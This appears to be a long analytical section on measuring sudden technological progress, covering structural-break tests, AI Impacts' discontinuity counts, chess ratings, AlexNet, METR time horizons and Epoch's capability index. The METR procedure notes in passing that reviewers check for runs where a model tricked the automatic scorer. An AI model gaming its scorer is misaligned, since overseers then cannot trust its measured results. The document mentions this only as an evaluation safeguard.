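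That conclusion holds only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang warn in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?* that the test can otherwise find a break where none exists. Most claims about inventions have this problem, because people usually suspect a date when they see the graph bend there. The standard remedy is to calculate F at every possible date, take the largest value (the sup-F) and compare it with a higher threshold. For two constants, the usual large-sample threshold is about 5.9, so the 5.3 in the example is no longer significant.

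Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists three major advances of the previous fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, methods for estimating that date, and tests that distinguish a broken trend from a random walk. The third is important for technology because a random walk can look like a broken trend. A significant result in a test for a break does not prove that the change was sudden, because a slow change in the trend can also produce one.

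Break tests need data from both before and after the suspected break. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, the test excludes dates too near the beginning or end of a series because they leave too few observations to estimate the trend. The methods reviewed in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) are also retrospective. They suit a historian who has decades of data from after an invention, but are little use for judging a record set last month.

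*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2002) develops a test that works with as little as one observation after the possible break. Chow's test can also handle that case, but only if the errors are independent and normally distributed, among other conditions. Andrews's test instead takes its threshold from the series itself, based on how badly the model fits similar short stretches of earlier data. This comparison is close to what a researcher wants to know about a new record, but it needs a long history. With only 20 earlier stretches, the strongest possible finding is that the model fits the new stretch worse than all 20.

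### What short series allow

Samples that economists consider small are large for technology data. *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (2008), an International Monetary Fund working paper, reports that a standard test for multiple breaks becomes unreliable in small samples, and proposes using simulations to find better thresholds. This helps with as few as 50 observations. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 observations, and they found most of the series too short even to test whether costs follow a random walk.

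*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses simulated AI progress to test a method that searches for a date at which the pace increased. The method could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The paper recommends using the method only to flag cases for a closer look.

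A careful test can still find a break in a short series if the change is large enough. *TasteVal* (Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. One of its metrics compares the computing power that human experts and a model need to reach the same result. It had been doubling every 14 months, but from December 2025 it doubled every three months. A sup-F test would give so strong a result by chance less than one time in a thousand. Only 48 per cent of resamples of the data gave that exact date, but most of the others gave a nearby one. A second metric, the quality of the final result, showed no significant break for the same models. This is good evidence that growth in the first metric sped up, but not that progress in AI research ability as a whole did.

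The shorter the series, the larger a jump must be to be statistically significant, and Farmer and Lafond's method makes the difference easy to calculate. The two earlier points that AI Impacts requires are too few to estimate the noise. With three yearly points, which give two changes, a value one year later must differ from the forecast by almost 16 times the estimated noise to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With five changes it must differ by 3.0 times the noise, and with 16 changes by 2.2 times.

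When a series is too short for a researcher to estimate its noise, they can use an estimate based on other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier. Across their 53 technologies, the noise, K, is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a cost that falls by 10 per cent a year, K is 0.096, or about one year's normal progress.

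With this estimate and only two past changes, a ten-year jump within a single year is 8.5 times the normal error. That would be very surprising even in such a short series, provided the technology is no noisier than most. If ten years have passed since the last known value, the same jump is only 1.3 times the normal error. In that case, finding one more record from within the gap would help more than a better test in determining whether the progress was sudden.

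## Progress series for AI systems

AI researchers have plenty of tests but few long series, because models soon solve each test. A test shows progress only while scores are well above zero and well below full marks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, enlarged its main set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that the set could not reliably measure the strongest models. To cover many years, a series needs either a scale with no upper limit or a way to link scores on each test to scores on the next.

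### Chess ratings and AlexNet

Chess has a scale with no top. The Elo system rates players by the results of their games against each other, and the gap between two ratings predicts how they will share the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A program rated 120 points above its opponent should score about two-thirds of the points in their games. A program can always raise its rating by beating the current best program.

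AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which has programs play thousands of games against each other on standard hardware. The series gives the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Measured against a linear trend, it has no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. A four-year jump in 2008 stands out, but a change in the test explains part of it. The SSDF moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also jumped without a change in hardware, so the program was better. But the average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points, which is roughly how much the SSDF's jump exceeded those on the other two lists.

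IBM's Deep Blue, the most famous chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The series can't show whether Deep Blue was a leap, because it was a purpose-built machine and the SSDF tests programs on ordinary computers. AI Impacts also took the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) doesn't provide an independent check, because its figures also come from the SSDF, mostly through Chess.com.

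When the neural network AlexNet entered the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Programs in the contest label photographs and get five guesses at each. In 2010, the contest's first year, the best entry got 28.2 per cent wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8 per cent. AlexNet's was 16.4 per cent, while every other team's that year was 25 per cent or more.

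The past trend therefore consists of a single yearly change, from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress for the raw error rate, four for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal. AI Impacts considers the last two more plausible, since cutting the error rate from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1.

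With so little data, a slightly different result in 2011 would have changed the estimate of AlexNet's jump a lot. On the raw error rate, the jump would have been 1.5 years if that year's winner had done one percentage point better, and 6.4 years if it had done one point worse. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity, but two years of results are too few to show how unusual AlexNet was. A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005, but its results could extend the trend only if somebody found programs that had entered both contests or ran old programs on the newer images.

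### How METR measures a time horizon

METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring each in the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, which has five steps:

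1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. There were 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026.
2. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times per task in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead.
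3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can produce. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scorer.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how much the left-hand side falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50 per cent, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4 and β is 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. That model has an 83 per cent chance of success on an 8-minute task and a 17 per cent chance on a 128-minute task. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which for this model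 would be just under ten minutes.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. It doesn't use the release dates to fit the curves, so the method doesn't build in any growth over time. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential trend fitted those years much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise.

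A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

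### When the tasks change

The January 2026 revision shows how much a series can depend on the choice of tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the group added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. It then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. It could not remeasure the rest, for reasons such as the developer having withdrawn the model.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
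|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the measured time horizon grew 16-fold on the old tasks and 59-fold on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

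For models from before 2023, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days. But the revision lowered GPT-4's time horizon and left GPT-3.5's unchanged, so progress in the joined series is slower up to GPT-4 and faster after it than in the old series. Some of the acceleration at GPT-4 may come from joining the two sets of estimates.

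The revision also doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but people had been timed completing only five of these. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared soon afterwards, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the task set nearly saturated and does not take the exact figure literally.

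That interval is wide enough that Opus 4.6 could have been either ahead of the trend or behind it. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 12 hours is 1.17 doublings, which would have taken about five months at 131 days each, so Opus 4.6 came two and a half months early. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, it was two and a half months late, and if the horizon was 66 hours, the model was 13 months early.

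### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision added much harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The best model in March 2025 could finish tasks that take about an hour.

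Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, according to Faisal. Few people have done the tasks from start to finish, probably because of the cost. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Estimated times are a particular problem for claims of sudden progress because they are concentrated among the longest tasks. If experts estimate twice the true time for those tasks and about the right time for shorter ones, the first models to manage the longest tasks will seem to gain an extra doubling, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress at the current pace.

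The update also included tasks that need judgement and that no computer can score. In one, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to use, and in another they graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful and that models graded the arguments worse than people did. The newer models' designs still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Three or four verbal grades like these can show that models improved but give no rate to extrapolate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

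### Criticisms of the time horizon

Every time horizon depends on human completion times that could reasonably have come out differently. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that other conventions could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the people it hired. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Including those attempts would increase the estimated task lengths.

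ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much these choices change the results. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, as one would expect if the errors affect all tasks alike. If every human time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. Years of progress at past rates depend only on such ratios, so they would change only if the error varied with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short.

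Nguyen and Fithian raise a more serious objection for measuring jumps. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one, shared by all 26 AI systems they studied, and it predicted results on held-out tasks better. Under the flexible relationship, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

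A small gain in ability could carry a model across the flat stretch and produce a large jump in its measured horizon. METR's researchers had also tried flexible curves, but they fitted a separate one to each model, and these did no better than straight lines. Current models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes, so the flat stretch affects the past trend more than it affects new records. It is unknown whether similar stretches exist among tasks of 20 or 50 hours.

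Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their own internal tasks. At 80 per cent success, the horizons on those tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

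METR had already warned against expecting the two to match. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it compares models with a newcomer to a project, who is slower than someone who knows the code. It also found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed the narrow choice of subjects by looking at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, although the data for many of them were weaker. It reports similar exponential trends in those fields, but at very different levels.

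Slower growth on real work would affect a claim of sudden progress, but a lower level alone does not, for the same reason that a constant error in human times doesn't. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. This finding should be taken seriously, but it covers four months at one company, and the extrapolated horizons were converted from another index, not measured by METR.

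### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many tests, or benchmarks. It belongs to the composite measures discussed earlier, but nobody has to choose the weights by hand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the statistical model behind it, which gives every AI model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

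score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent on it. The slope (α) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120, and all slopes are 0.1. Model A scores 73 per cent on it, which puts A's capability at 130. A scores only 27 per cent on a new benchmark, so the new benchmark has a difficulty of 140. A later model, B, scores 73 per cent on the new benchmark, which puts B's capability at 150. On the old benchmark, B would score 95 per cent and a model with a capability of 160 would score 98 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

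Model A connects the two benchmarks. If no model had been tested on both, and no chain of other benchmarks linked them, adding 50 points to both model B and the new benchmark would not change any predicted score. One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes the slopes. If the slopes are unknown, the new benchmark needs at least two shared models of different ability, much as two price series need at least two overlapping years. Developers withdraw old models, so researchers have to run them on new benchmarks while they are still available.

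Epoch AI's index has the same logistic shape as METR's curve. The main difference, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that METR ties difficulty to human time, while the index relies only on the scores. It can therefore include tests that nobody has timed people on, but its points are harder to interpret. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If that is right, the size of a jump on the index has no meaning. The equation does give a spacing between models, and researchers can test that spacing by checking whether it predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. But the flat stretch in METR's data suggests that a reasonable-looking scale can be distorted in places.

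A recent record shows how the sum works. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a score of 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain is worth

(174 − 169) / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

The size of the jump is 4.3 months minus the time since GPT-6 Astra's release. If two months had passed, Fable 5.2 was 2.3 months ahead of the last record's trend. If GPT-6 Astra came out before about the start of July, Fable 5.2 was not ahead. Either way, the jump is far smaller than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Epoch AI found on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

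Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning gain 6 points a year, so at that rate the same five points would equal ten months of progress. Epoch AI also notes that the faster progress it found on this index and two other metrics is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

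### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that the company would give only selected organisations access. The announcement was both a public warning and an advertisement, and most outsiders could not test the model themselves.

In its June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting them, which means writing attacks that use those flaws. It accepted that there had been a real jump in exploitation, to about seven months ahead of trend. It was not convinced by the evidence on finding flaws and judged the practical gain there unclear. "Better at hacking" was therefore too broad a metric, since the claim of a leap holds only for exploitation.

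Time horizons were little help. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May and warned the same day that results above 16 hours were unreliable. A series with few hard tasks left tends to miss a jump or give it a confidence interval too wide to be useful.

METR's chart of Anthropic's models on an index called AECI also provides some evidence about whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the points quite well. In its own assessment, METR had rejected a jump with no change of rate. With so few models before and after Mythos, several combinations of jump and slope would probably fit about equally well.

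### Unreleased models

Unreleased models are missing from these series, like the Chinese supercomputers that never appeared on the TOP500 list. A public model's release date shows only that somebody had reached its level by then, and the developer may have done so months earlier.

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the calculation of jumps. If every model comes out two months after it is ready, the public record is two months late throughout but rises at the true rate. A change in the delay, however, can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company's best model improves by exactly one point a month. The model it releases in month 20, after the usual two-month delay, scores 18. In month 24 it releases a model on the day it is ready, and that model scores 24. The public record has gained six points in four months, so the new model looks two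 months ahead of trend.

When the underlying progress is steady, the false jump equals the reduction in the delay. A shorter delay could therefore account for the whole seven-month jump claimed for Mythos only if at least seven months normally passed before anyone outside Anthropic saw its models. A longer delay can make a field look stalled while its best models keep improving.

Public models can be missing too. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. If one of these held the record, its progress appears on the chart as part of the next model's gain.

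METR's AECI chart includes some unreleased Anthropic models. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay equates to about three weeks of progress. Others have no public counterpart, and including them for one company but not its rivals will exaggerate that company's lead. dprkay redrew the chart with only public models so that readers can see what the unreleased ones add.

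Outsiders can't check the private data points. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report. By the standards used for the cotton gin, the estimate is a single report from a competent source whose measurements outsiders can't see. It should be shown beside the public series, with its own grade, until Anthropic releases the models or the data.

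## Comparing technologies measured in different ways

The yttrium superconductor of 1987 raised the temperature record by 58 kelvins, and the *Great Eastern* raised the tonnage record by about 19,000 tons. Suppose a new solar panel cuts the price of a watt by 20 cents. Nobody can tell from these figures which advance was the largest, because kelvins, tons and dollars per watt can't be converted into one another.

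Dividing each gain by the yearly rate of progress before it removes the metric's units and gives a number of years. The superconductor's gain of 58 kelvins, divided by 0.41 kelvin a year, is 141 years. The result is the same in degrees Fahrenheit, where the gain is 104 and the past rate is 0.74 a year. For an exponential trend, the result is also the same whether ships are measured by length or by volume, provided they keep their shape. The logarithm of volume grows three times as fast as the logarithm of length, but any jump in it is also three times as large.

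### Two tenfold gains

Suppose two technologies each improve tenfold in a single year. One is a glue that had been getting stronger by 0.1 per cent a year, and the other is a data link that had been getting faster by 30 per cent a year. Their jumps are

glue: ln(10) / ln(1.001) − 1 ≈ 2,303 years

data link: ln(10) / ln(1.3) − 1 ≈ 7.8 years

The glue is a very large discontinuity, while the data link doesn't reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A century of progress makes the glue 10.5 per cent stronger and the data link about 250 billion times faster. A modest improvement can therefore be a large discontinuity in a technology that improves slowly, while one that improves fast can hardly produce a large discontinuity.

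One defence of the unit is that slow fields may be slow because progress in them is hard. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* attributes differences in rates partly to how strongly a machine's components affect one another. In machines that carry power, engineers have to match parts and deal with side effects such as waste heat, so changing one part often means changing others. Chips that process information are easier to divide into independent parts. If strengthening the glue by 10.5 per cent takes as much work as a 250-billion-fold gain in data links, it is fair to call both a century of progress. But a field can also be slow because few people are trying, as with tall structures for most of the past four thousand years, and a century of progress may then take very little work.

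The number of years a gain represents also grows without limit as the past rate approaches zero. A 10 per cent gain in one year is 9 years ahead of a trend of 1 per cent a year, 94 years ahead of a trend of 0.1 per cent and 952 years ahead of a trend of 0.01 per cent.

Very low rates of progress are not unusual. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) looked at eleven data series and found 18 plateaus among 23 periods of progress. It identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and notes that they often last for decades.

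After a plateau, a trivial new record can greatly change the size of the measured jump. Suppose a record grows by 2 per cent a year for 40 years, stands still for 20 and then rises by half. By AI Impacts' formula this is a jump of half a year, because the gain roughly makes up for the progress missed during the plateau. Suppose instead that somebody had beaten the old record by 0.1 per cent one year before the big gain. The same gain is then a jump of 29 years, because only one year has passed since the last record and the past rate, which now includes the plateau, falls to 1.3 per cent a year.

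Rouen Cathedral's 307-year jump is similar. The previous record was only two years old, and the past rate was an average over almost 12,000 years. The choice of trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was anywhere from 11 to 1,787 years ahead, depending on the trend used.

### Other common scales

The simplest alternative is the ratio of the new value to the old one, which needs no past trend. But the ratio depends on the choice of measure, since a ship scaled up to twice the length has eight times the volume. It also needs a scale with a true zero. The 1987 superconductor beat the old record by a factor of 2.7 in kelvins, but in degrees Celsius both temperatures are negative and the ratio is meaningless. Ratios of percentages can also mislead, since a program that goes from 90 to 99 per cent correct has improved by a factor of only 1.1 but makes a tenth as many errors.

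Another scale is the share of all logarithmic progress that came in one step:

share = ln(new value / last value) / ln(new value / first value)

A step's share of all the progress in a series cannot exceed 100 per cent, so slow earlier progress cannot inflate it without limit. Its weakness is that it depends on where the series begins. A later start leaves out early progress and makes every remaining step look more important.

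A researcher can also compare the gain with the typical forecast error, as in Farmer and Lafond's model. The table shows the glue and the data link on all these scales. Each series is assumed to have begun 50 years ago, and the typical error is estimated from Farmer and Lafond's finding that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily.

| Scale | Glue | Data link |
|---|---|---|
| New value divided by old value | 10 | 10 |
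| Years ahead of trend | 2,303 | 7.8 |
| Share of all logarithmic progress | 98% | 15% |
| Gain beyond the forecast, divided by the normal error | About 110 | About 8 |

The last row is the most informative for the data link. Its gain was an extraordinary eight times the normal error, and still about six times after the rough correction for the tendency of good years to follow good years, yet it is not even a moderate discontinuity. The figure for the glue is less reliable because Farmer and Lafond left out technologies that showed no significant improvement.

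The scales also rank real cases differently.

| Record | Years ahead of trend | New value divided by old value | Share of all logarithmic progress up to that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, power by weight | 6,800 | 2,400 | 86% |
| *Great Eastern*, tonnage | 416 | 6.0 | 66% |
| Rouen Cathedral, standing height | 307 | 1.03 | 0.7% |
| Yttrium superconductor, temperature | 140 | 2.7 | 31% |
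| George Washington Bridge, span | About 130 | 1.9 | 18% |

Rouen Cathedral ranks above the superconductor and the bridge in years of progress but far below them on the other two scales. The other four are substantial on every scale, which is better evidence of a leap than any single number. A researcher who reports years of progress should at least give the ratio and the past rate as well.

### Improvement rates in 28 fields

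An improvement rate describes a whole trend instead of one jump, and researchers can compare it directly between fields because its unit is always "per year". Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, define it as the constant k in

q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

In this formula, q is performance at time t and q₀ is performance at the starting time t₀. The metric should include what affects a buyer's decision, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. Researchers usually write k as a percentage, which is close to the annual growth rate for slow fields but too low for fast ones. A k of 0.03 means growth of about 3 per cent a year, while a k of 0.65 means about 92 per cent.

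*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the rates for Magee and colleagues' 28 fields and two that researchers added later. The table shows seven of the 28.

| Field | Metric | k | Years to double | Gain equal to ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 0.031 | 22 | 1.4-fold |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 0.070 | 9.9 | 2.0-fold |
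| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 0.095 | 7.3 | 2.6-fold |
| Cameras | Sensitivity to light | 0.156 | 4.4 | 4.8-fold |
| Genome sequencing | DNA letters per dollar | 0.293 | 2.4 | 19-fold |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 | 1.9 | 38-fold |
| Optical communication | Data rate times distance, per dollar | 0.651 | 1.1 | 670-fold |

The fastest of the 28 fields improves 21 times as fast as the slowest, and the median k is about 0.15. Most of the slow fields handle energy or shape materials, and most of the fast ones handle information. Some rates come from very little data, such as those for 3D printing and fuel cells, which have only five points each.

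The final column shows that AI Impacts' threshold requires a much larger jump in some technologies than in others. A sudden 1.5-fold increase in a motor's power per kilogram would count as a moderate discontinuity, but a sudden 500-fold improvement in optical communication would not.

According to Singh and colleagues, k is roughly constant within a field, over time and across different measures of productivity. Comparing Triulzi and Magee's table with the one in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* is a partial check, since both take most of their data from the same research group.

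| Field | One series | k | Another series | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | Power per dollar, 1896–1971 | 0.071 | Power per kilogram, 1896–2002 | 0.057 |
| Magnetic storage | Tape capacity per dollar, 1952–2004 | 0.246 | Disk capacity by volume, 1970–2003 | 0.319 |
| Wireless | Data rate, 1946–2009 | 0.260 | Data rate, 1970–2009 | 0.504 |
| Communication by wire | Data rate of the internet backbone, 1965–2004 | 0.359 | Data rate per dollar, 1858–1983 | 0.143 |

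The engine and storage series agree fairly well, although they measure different things. The two wireless series use the same metric but differ by almost a factor of two, because one starts 24 years earlier. A tenfold gain in a year would be 7.9 years ahead of the slower wireless trend and 3.6 years ahead of the faster one. The figures for communication by wire differ even more, but their metrics, periods and equipment also differ.

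A technology's rate of progress can change a lot over time. For CT scanners, k was 1.81 from 1971 to 1976, when the technology was new, but only 0.37 from 1971 to 2006. The diffusion study tested whether progress slows as products spread and found no significant difference across 18 products. That test would easily miss a slowdown, because each later period also included the earlier one. So the similarity of rates within a field is a useful rule of thumb, but measuring a jump still requires the rate for the right metric and years.

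### What AI Impacts counted

Years of progress allowed AI Impacts to add up its results for 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| Count | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

The 14 large, robust discontinuities came from ten events because some events set records in several related series. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three, all in series of structure heights. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, in tonnage and displacement, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight for two, in passengers and military payloads. The other seven events account for one each. Adding another closely related metric would have raised the number of discontinuities without adding a new event, so the number of events is a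 better guide to how often leaps occur.

AI Impacts calls the frequency it found a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Such a choice can greatly inflate the frequency. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 trends (5 per cent) contain a large jump, and that people suggest 25 of those 50 for study, along with 50 of the other 950. A third of the 75 suggested trends would then contain a large jump. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32 per cent of its trends, so its result is compatible with a much lower rate among technologies in general.

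Uneven searching has the opposite effect, because AI Impacts covered some trends for only a few decades and sometimes looked at only one development. Selection probably had the larger effect, but nobody has measured either, so it is reasonable to call the bound loose. The threshold is also a problem, because a count of ten-year jumps is not very informative about fields that improve as fast as optical communication.

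In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking all 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity (12 of them "big"), 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. This method can include technologies for which no figures survive, but it relies on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles.

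Eight of the 50 technologies were also in AI Impacts' study. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and an AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had found three of the eight to be discontinuous, all three large and robust. If the same were true of three-sevenths of Sempere's 12 big cases, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10 per cent, would have a large, robust discontinuity, which is close to Sempere's estimate of four. The overlap is too small to give a precise rate, since three out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent.

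### Rates per trend, per year and per record

AI Impacts measures the frequency of large, robust discontinuities in several ways, so its figures differ widely. These discontinuities occurred in 32 per cent of trends, at an average of 0.1 per cent a year, and made up 1.4 per cent of new data points. They also accounted for 14 per cent of all progress, or 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

These figures have different denominators. Suppose a trend lasts 200 years and contains 40 records, one of which is a large jump that produced 30 per cent of the progress. The trend certainly contains a jump, but a randomly chosen year has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing it, and a randomly chosen record has a 2.5 per cent chance of being it. A randomly chosen level of performance has a 30 per cent chance of falling within the jump.

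The yearly rate also depends on how the researcher averages the series. Suppose one series has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years. The average of the two rates is 0.5 per cent a year. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives 0.01 per cent, which is 50 times lower.

AI Impacts' 0.1 per cent is an average of separate rates. The group gives about 0.02 per cent when it pools all the years, apparently including smaller and less robust discontinuities. AI Impacts warns that thousands of years of poor early data strongly affect the pooled figure. The altitude series alone begins about 350,000 years ago.

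Sempere's figures change in the same way. The average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. Starting the count in 1750, or later for newer technologies, and leaving out printing reduces the wait to 88 years, a rate of about 1 per cent a year. Both rates apply only to technologies that had a big discontinuity at some point.

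### Base rates in the argument about AI

In February 2018, AI Impacts first published its case against expecting abrupt AI progress. It knew of no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It kept this phrase when it updated the page in May 2020, shortly after counting 88 discontinuities in 38 trends. The base rate is very low when measured per year (0.1 per cent), but not when measured as a share of trends (32 per cent).

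Which of these figures to use for AI depends on the question. For the chance of a large, robust jump in the next 20 years, the starting estimate is about 2 per cent, or 0.1 per cent a year for 20 years. For the chance that AI will pass human level in the middle of such a jump, it is about 14 per cent, the share of progress that came in jumps. Both estimates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because of the way AI Impacts chose its trends.

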